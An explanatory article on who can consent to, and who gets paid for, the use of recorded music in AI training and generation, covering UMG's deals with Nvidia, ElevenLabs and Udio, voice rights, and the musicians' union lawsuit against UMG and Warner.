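Several people usually have a stake in a recording, so even a reliable measure of each song's influence would not settle whom to ask for consent or whom to pay. Suppose a singer signed to UMG records a ballad she wrote with a friend, working with a producer, a session drummer and a backing singer. UMG owns the master, and two publishers each control half of the composition. To train a model on the ballad, Nvidia could probably get all the permission it needed from UMG and the publishers, without asking any of the five people who made the song.

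The table shows the usual position in the United States, assuming that training needs a licence. Individual contracts can change any of it.

| Who | Training a model on the track | Letting fans remix it | Imitating a voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Agrees for the master | Agrees for the master | Cannot agree on the strength of the master alone |
| Publishers and songwriters | Agree for the composition | Agree for the composition | No say |
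| Featured singer | No veto unless her contract gives her one | No veto by law, but UMG has promised to ask | Can refuse where state law protects her voice |
| Producer | No veto without a share of the master or the song | The same | No say |
| Session drummer | No veto | No veto | Rarely recognisable enough to have a claim |
| Backing singer | No veto | No veto | Can object if people would recognise the voice |

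The law firm CMS thinks AI developers may eventually need separate permissions, at separate prices, for using a voice and for reusing a composition.

### How labels gain the right to decide

A label's power over a recording comes mostly from a contract, which the artist may have signed decades before anyone thought of training AI on music. The rap duo Salt-N-Pepa's 1986 contract made a production company "the sole and exclusive owner" of their masters, according to Bloomberg's *Salt-N-Pepa's Copyright-Clawback Row With Universal Is Dismissed*. US law lets artists reclaim copyrights they once transferred, usually after 35 years, and the duo sued UMG under that law. Judge Denise Cote dismissed the case in January 2026 because nothing in the 1986 agreements indicated that the duo had ever owned the copyrights or transferred them. Artists in that position have no copyright they could use to stop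 UMG from licensing their records for AI training.

Session musicians have even less control, since they normally play for a fee and the company that hired them owns the result. Producers usually give up their rights in the master too, for a fee and a small share of the royalties. A producer who also wrote part of the music has a songwriter's rights in the composition.

Songwriters tend to have more say over changes to their songs. The majors plan to get writers' approval for AI remixes and mashups "for legal reasons", according to Complete Music Update's *US musicians’ union sues Universal and Warner over AI deals* (2026). This plan suggests they doubt that their existing contracts are enough. A co-writer may still be unable to prevent training, because in the United States one co-owner of a song can normally grant a non-exclusive licence without the others, as long as the others are paid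 their share.

Performers have stronger rights in some other countries. Complete Music Update reported that the organisations behind the June 2026 open letter cited "moral" and "neighbouring" rights, as well as rights over image and personality. Neighbouring rights are performers' rights in their recorded performances, which they often sign over to a label. Moral rights let people object to the mistreatment of their work and are harder to sign away. A French singer could perhaps use moral rights against a degrading remix of a record that the label owns, but those rights are much less likely to stop a company from training a model to describe the record.

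### The separate right in a voice

Many US states give people a right of publicity, which lets them control the commercial use of their identity. The Trichordist blog's *Human Made, Human Paid* (2026) argues that owning a recording does not give a label this right, even if the recording was made under a contract that treats the musician as an employee. The blog's founder, David Lowery, is suing Suno on much the same argument, so the blog is not a neutral source. But the distinction between copying a record and imitating a person is well established. UMG can let an AI company copy the ballad's master, but the singer may still have a claim if the company's product generates new songs in her voice.

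The amended complaint in Jason Isbell's case against Suno applies this argument to a model that Suno says it trained only on licensed music. According to Houghton, the plaintiffs allege that Suno's v6 model still accepts their names as prompts. Typing the name of the salsa bandleader Willie Colón produced trombone salsa, once with his name in the lyrics. Suno says its current models convert an artist's name into a general description of musical characteristics. If the plaintiffs are right, a label's licence could make the training lawful but still leave Suno liable for the model's output.

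The right of publicity varies a good deal from place to place. The plaintiffs rely on the publicity laws of 14 states and Puerto Rico. Suno objected that the first four plaintiffs could not sue under the laws of states where they did not live, so they added musicians from ten more states and the heirs of two dead musicians.

Singers also have some protection through their union. In April 2024, SAG-AFTRA, which represents singers as well as actors, reached a tentative agreement with UMG and other labels whose AI rules included "clear and conspicuous consent" and minimum pay, according to Hits Daily Double's *SAG-AFTRA, RECORD LABELS REACH PACT COVERING AI*. The ballad's backing singer may therefore have rights that its drummer lacks. The agreement runs until 31 December 2026, so these terms will soon be open to negotiation again.

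An artist can also give up control of their voice by contract. In October 2026, The Trichordist publicised a panel on "hidden right of publicity waivers" in AI opt-ins. A singer who agrees to let fans remix one song should check whether the same form lets the label license her voice for anything else.

### How far UMG's consent pledge goes

Sir Lucian Grainge's pledge of October 2025 has two parts. UMG will not license a model that "uses an artist's voice" without the artist's consent, or one that "generates new songs which incorporate an artist's existing songs" (Music Business Worldwide). A voice clone clearly falls under the first part and a remix tool under the second. A general song generator is harder to place. "Incorporate" could mean that listeners can recognise part of an existing song in the output, or only that the model learned from that song. The first, narrower meaning is more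 natural.

Music Flamingo describes music but generates no songs, so it seems to fall outside both parts. Someone could argue that it "uses" a voice when it analyses a vocal and calls it "bright and breathy", but on that reading UMG would have to ask every singer before it licensed almost any training on vocal recordings. Complete Music Update reported that the majors are apparently not asking artists before Udio trains on their catalogues.

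Grainge's later remarks also favour the narrow meaning. On 21 May 2026, hours after UMG agreed to let fans make AI covers and remixes, he said of the deal, "Name and likeness, voice are all opt in" (Wieduwilt, 2026, *Lucian Grainge draws UMG's AI line*). He did not mention training. Under the narrow meaning, UMG could extend Music Flamingo with recordings by thousands of artists without asking any of them and still keep its pledge.

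UMG has a reasonable case for not asking artists for consent if Nvidia only runs the existing model over the catalogue to build a search index. Record labels already give streaming services information about a song's genre and mood, and few artists would expect a veto over each description. Training the model further on the catalogue is different because the effects stay in the model, which Nvidia could use in other products. An artist might accept a model that recommends her songs but object to the same model writing captions for a song generator. UMG could seek consent whenever the purpose changes, but it has not promised to.

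The Council of Music Makers welcomed Grainge's commitment on voices but objected to "the implication Universal is assuming consent in every other scenario" (Complete Music Update, 2025). The pledge also mentions only artists. UMG may extend it in practice to songwriters who do not perform, but nothing in the wording suggests that a session drummer would get a say.

### Advice from a few artists and consent from the rest

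The artists in UMG and Nvidia's incubator will be able to give advice. Both companies would be foolish to ignore all of it, but they could ignore any particular piece. For example, if a producer at Abbey Road said that the model should not learn from the separate instrument tracks of old sessions, UMG could still give Nvidia the tracks. Under an opt-in rule, Nvidia could not use them until the right people had agreed.

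Even if the incubator's members had a veto, they could not consent on behalf of the thousands of other artists whose records trained a tool. The members may also be unusually keen on AI, since people who dislike it are less likely to join.

Labels have made this harder to follow by using "opt in" for a decision that the artist does not make. When a label "opts in" its catalogue, the artist is at most told about it. Artists' organisations complained about such default opt-ins in June 2026.

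### What participating artists agree to

UMG's September 2026 agreement with ElevenLabs is the best comparison with the Nvidia partnership, because UMG announced both as responsible AI but described the artists' part very differently. UMG said ElevenLabs will build a platform on "licensed music and artist participation". Fans will be able to make remixes, mashups and new interpretations of tracks from "participating artists and songwriters". They will also get "personalized vocal experiences", which the companies did not explain. If these involve imitating a singer, Grainge's pledge would require the singer's consent.

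Participation most naturally means that fans can remix only songs whose artists have agreed. UMG did not say whether ElevenLabs will also train the model only on those songs. A remix tool needs a model already trained on how drums, voices and harmonies fit together, and that training could include records by artists who never joined. A singer could then keep fans from remixing her ballad while the software used what it had learned from it to remix someone else's song.

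UMG and ElevenLabs also did not say how an artist joins or withdraws, whether one songwriter can refuse for the others, or what happens to existing remixes when someone leaves. They will offer the platform separately from ElevenLabs' current song generator, but they did not say whether UMG's licence allows training for the generator. Their agreement covers further products, but they described artist participation only for the first.

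Udio's licensed platform will reportedly be called Starstruck. According to Music Business Worldwide's *US musicians’ union files opposition to Universal and Warner motions to dismiss*, it will have four modes (Cover, Reimagine, Remix and Create), each built around artists and recordings that have opted in. Users must reportedly pick an artist and a recording before they generate anything, so Udio could pay the owners based on use. The participating rightsholders will reportedly own the output.

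If the majors do not ask artists about training, an artist who refuses to let fans remix her songs might still have them used to train Udio's model. She might also earn nothing from it, because the payments reported so far are for artists who opt in. UMG has not ruled out either possibility.

| Question | ElevenLabs platform | Udio's Starstruck | Nvidia partnership |
|---|---|---|---|
| What do artists opt in to? | Remixes, mashups, new interpretations and vocal features | Covers, remixes and new tracks based on their recordings | No opt-in announced |
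| Does training need the artist's consent? | Not disclosed | Apparently not | Not disclosed |
| Who should be paid? | Artists and songwriters | Artists and songwriters | "Rightsholders" |
| What is their share? | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

None of the three announcements mentioned session musicians, whose union sued UMG in June 2026 over the Udio deal.

### The musicians' union's case against UMG and Warner

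The American Federation of Musicians represents about 70,000 professional musicians in the United States and Canada. On 5 June 2026, it sued UMG and Warner in a federal court in New York. The union accuses them of licensing its members' recordings to AI companies "without compensation or credit", according to Music Business Worldwide's *Musicians’ union sues UMG and Warner Music*. The AI companies are Udio in UMG's case and both Udio and Suno in Warner's. On 24 July, the union amended its complaint to replace Warner's parent company as a defendant with two Warner labels. The union has not sued Nvidia or mentioned the Nvidia partnership.

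This is a contract case, so the outcome does not depend on fair use. The contract is the Sound Recording Labor Agreement, which the union negotiates with the major labels. American Federation of Musicians' *First Amended Complaint and Jury Trial Demand* (2026) quotes Article 21(a), which deals with "new uses", meaning uses for a purpose that the agreement does not cover. If a label puts a recording made under the agreement since January 1954 to a new use, it must pay the musicians what they would have earned by recording the music for that purpose, at the rate in the union agreement that covers that kind of work.

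For example, if a label licenses a 1985 record for a film, the drummer should get what the union's film agreement would pay him to record the same part for that film today. For some uses, such as video games, other paragraphs of Article 21 replace this calculation with a percentage of the label's licensing revenue.

The union has no agreement for AI training, as its lawyer admitted to Judge Edgardo Ramos on 21 July. Two weeks later, UMG asked the judge to dismiss the case on that ground. It argues that Article 21(a) takes its rate from another agreement, and that a payment based on an agreement that does not exist "is no payment at all" (Music Business Worldwide's *UMG asks court to dismiss US musicians' union lawsuit*). UMG had earlier called the clause "a rate-conversion provision, not an open-ended royalty provision" (Music Business Worldwide's *US musicians' union files amended lawsuit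 against Universal and Warner*).

Ramos summarised UMG's position as an obligation to sit down with the union and work out how musicians will benefit, and UMG's lawyer replied, "Exactly." UMG and the union are already negotiating their next labour agreement, and UMG says the AI terms belong there. Warner accused the union of trying to put "a judicial thumb on the negotiation scales".

The union replies that Article 21(a) applies to every new use, including those with no rate yet. It says that in 1999 labels gained the freedom to reuse recordings for unforeseen purposes and agreed to pay for that reuse in return. UMG's reading of the clause would "swallow the bargain", according to Complete Music Update's *AFM insists ‘new use’ clause in its musicians agreement applies to AI* (2026). It would be odd for a clause about unforeseen uses to require payment only when someone had already foreseen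 the use and set a price. But the union must explain how a judge should calculate a payment when the contract sets no rate.

It has suggested two existing rates. Its agreements already cover streaming services and films, where AI songs may end up. The labour agreement also has a rate for sampling, which includes encoding part of a recording into a computer for playback in another song. Neither rate fits training very well, because nobody knows at the time of training where a song will end up, and a generator usually produces new audio rather than playing back part of the original.

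Warner's lawyer told Ramos that the contract's rates for video games and foreign licensing came from negotiated settlements of earlier disputes over whether any union agreement applied. That supports the labels' view that rates for new uses are set through bargaining. The union answers that the same history also shows the parties have long disagreed about what the clause means. At this stage, the union needs only a plausible reading of the clause for the case to proceed.

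The union's claim about notice looks stronger than its claim about payment. Under Article 21(a), labels must tell the union which recordings they have licensed for a new use, to whom and for what purpose. They can do this whether or not a payment rate exists. The union says UMG and Warner have not identified any recordings they licensed to Udio or Suno. Without that information, musicians would struggle to work out what they are owed.

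Ramos seemed open to some of this. He asked the labels why they shouldn't pay the music's authors, and compared AI to sampling in rap, which unions, artists and labels eventually settled through negotiation. He has paused the exchange of evidence while the parties talk, but if he lets the case continue, UMG and Warner could have to disclose their AI contracts, according to *AFM Union Battles UMG and Warner Over AI Licensing Payouts* (Houghton, 2026).

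In mid-September, Ramos was still considering the requests for dismissal, and no ruling had emerged by early December 2026. The contract talks were due to resume on 3 November, according to the American Federation of Musicians' *Human Made Human Paid* (2026), and neither side has announced a deal. The Labor Heritage Foundation's *‘Human Made, Human Paid’* (2026) reports that the union wants its members to be able to approve or refuse the use of their music for AI training, and to receive credit and pay. A right to refuse would go well beyond what the union seeks in court, because Article 21(a) lets labels reuse recordings if they pay and give notice.

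### What a ruling would mean for the Nvidia partnership

A ruling for the union could affect Nvidia's partnership if UMG supplies recordings for further training. The union's complaint also refers to any future agreement between UMG and "similar AI music services". Nvidia's model, Music Flamingo, is not much like Udio, but training it is not obviously a way to sell records. If Ramos ruled that AI training in general is a new use, UMG would probably have to pay the musicians whose recordings were used to train the model.

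The duty to give notice may reach further. The union says the form attached to the labour agreement covers "any sale, lease, transfer or other permission to use a recording". If UMG let Nvidia copy union recordings for a new purpose, UMG might have to tell the union which recordings were involved, name Nvidia and state the intended use. Musicians could then learn details of the partnership that neither company has been willing to publish.

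If the union won only because AI songs end up on streaming services, or because training resembles sampling, the ruling would not help it with Music Flamingo, which produces text. UMG could also argue that the labour agreement already covers using the model to help people find records, because that is part of selling them. That argument would be fairly strong for a search index and weaker for training.

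Article 21(a) bases pay on what musicians would earn for a recording session, not on the label's income, so UMG could owe its session musicians money even if Nvidia paid it nothing for the recordings. But if UMG wins, it could give Nvidia the same recordings without paying the musicians, at least until a new labour agreement requires payment.

Many musicians would gain nothing from either outcome. The labour agreement covers recordings made in the United States and Canada, so a violinist who played at Abbey Road would have to rely on some other contract or law.

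### How AI income would reach artists

UMG has said artists will benefit from its AI deals, but not by how much. When it settled with Udio, it said the new licences would bring "further revenue opportunities for UMG artists and songwriters", in addition to the settlement (Music Business Worldwide's *Universal Music settles Udio lawsuit, strikes deal for licensed AI music platform*). Bloomberg understood this to mean that artists will receive money from both the settlement and the licences (*Universal Music Settles Lawsuit With AI Startup Udio*, 2025). In reply to the musicians' union, a spokesperson said UMG signs responsible AI licences to ensure that artists and songwriters "are compensated".

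Sony has more clearly promised to share "all revenues" with its artists and songwriters, "whether from training or related to outputs", according to Music Business Worldwide's *Judge denies Sony Music bid to add over 30,000 recordings*. Under that promise, Sony can't keep all the income from either training or outputs, though it could still keep most of each payment.

Houghton's claim that the major labels keep 100% of the proceeds from these deals is probably overstated, since UMG has said publicly that its artists will be paid and nobody outside the company has seen the accounts. Complete Music Update (2026) describes a more likely arrangement, in which the majors decide for themselves what royalty to pay artists and offer session musicians nothing.

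Once UMG credits money to an artist, the artist's unrecouped balance determines what happens to it. Suppose UMG attributes $10,000 of AI income to the ballad's master, and the singer's contract gives her 20%.

| Her unrecouped balance | UMG credits her | She receives | Her balance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $2,000 | $0 | $48,000 |
| $1,500 | $2,000 | $500 | $0 |
| None | $2,000 | $2,000 | $0 |

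In the first case, UMG keeps the $10,000 in cash and can still truthfully say that it shared the income. The singer does not have to repay her balance out of pocket, so the credit helps her only if her records eventually earn enough to clear the rest. The credit may be worth nothing to a singer whose career is over.

The 20% share is also open to argument. Recording contracts often give artists a higher share of income when a record is licensed to another company, commonly half, than they do for ordinary sales and streams. If UMG treated the AI money as licensing income, the singer's credit would rise from $2,000 to $5,000. Contracts that predate AI may not make clear which rate applies.

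UMG could choose to pay artists in cash even if they owe it money. It has agreed to something similar before. When Taylor Swift signed with UMG in 2018, she said it had promised to share the proceeds of any sale of its Spotify shares with its artists, without deducting what they owed. UMG has not made that promise for income from Udio, ElevenLabs or Nvidia.

A lump sum also has to be divided among recordings. If Udio had paid €50 million and UMG spread it evenly over three million recordings, each would get about €17, and an artist on a 20% royalty would be credited with about €3.30 per track. UMG could instead divide the money by streams, which would send most of it to stars, or pay only for recordings found in Udio's training data. Most artists would get small amounts under any of these rules, so control over future uses of their music may be worth more to them than a share of the settlement.

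Songwriters are paid through a publisher, under a separate contract and often with an unrecouped balance of their own. Before that, someone must decide how to divide an AI payment between the composition and the master recording. A company that owns both a label and a publisher, as UMG does, could allocate more to whichever side passes less of the money on to artists or writers. There is no evidence that UMG has done so, but artists cannot rule it out without seeing the split.

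In most cases, session musicians have no royalty account, which is why the union's contract matters so much to them. US law on internet radio royalties offers a possible model. By statute, the owner of the master gets half, the featured artist gets 45%, and session musicians and backing singers, as groups, get 2.5% each through a fund. The featured artist's share does not pass through the label, so the label cannot apply it to an unrecouped balance. If the labels divided $10,000 of AI income in the same way, the ballad's singer would receive $4,500 in cash, and $250 would go to session musicians. UMG could agree to a similar split in its current talks with the union, without waiting for a court ruling or better attribution software.
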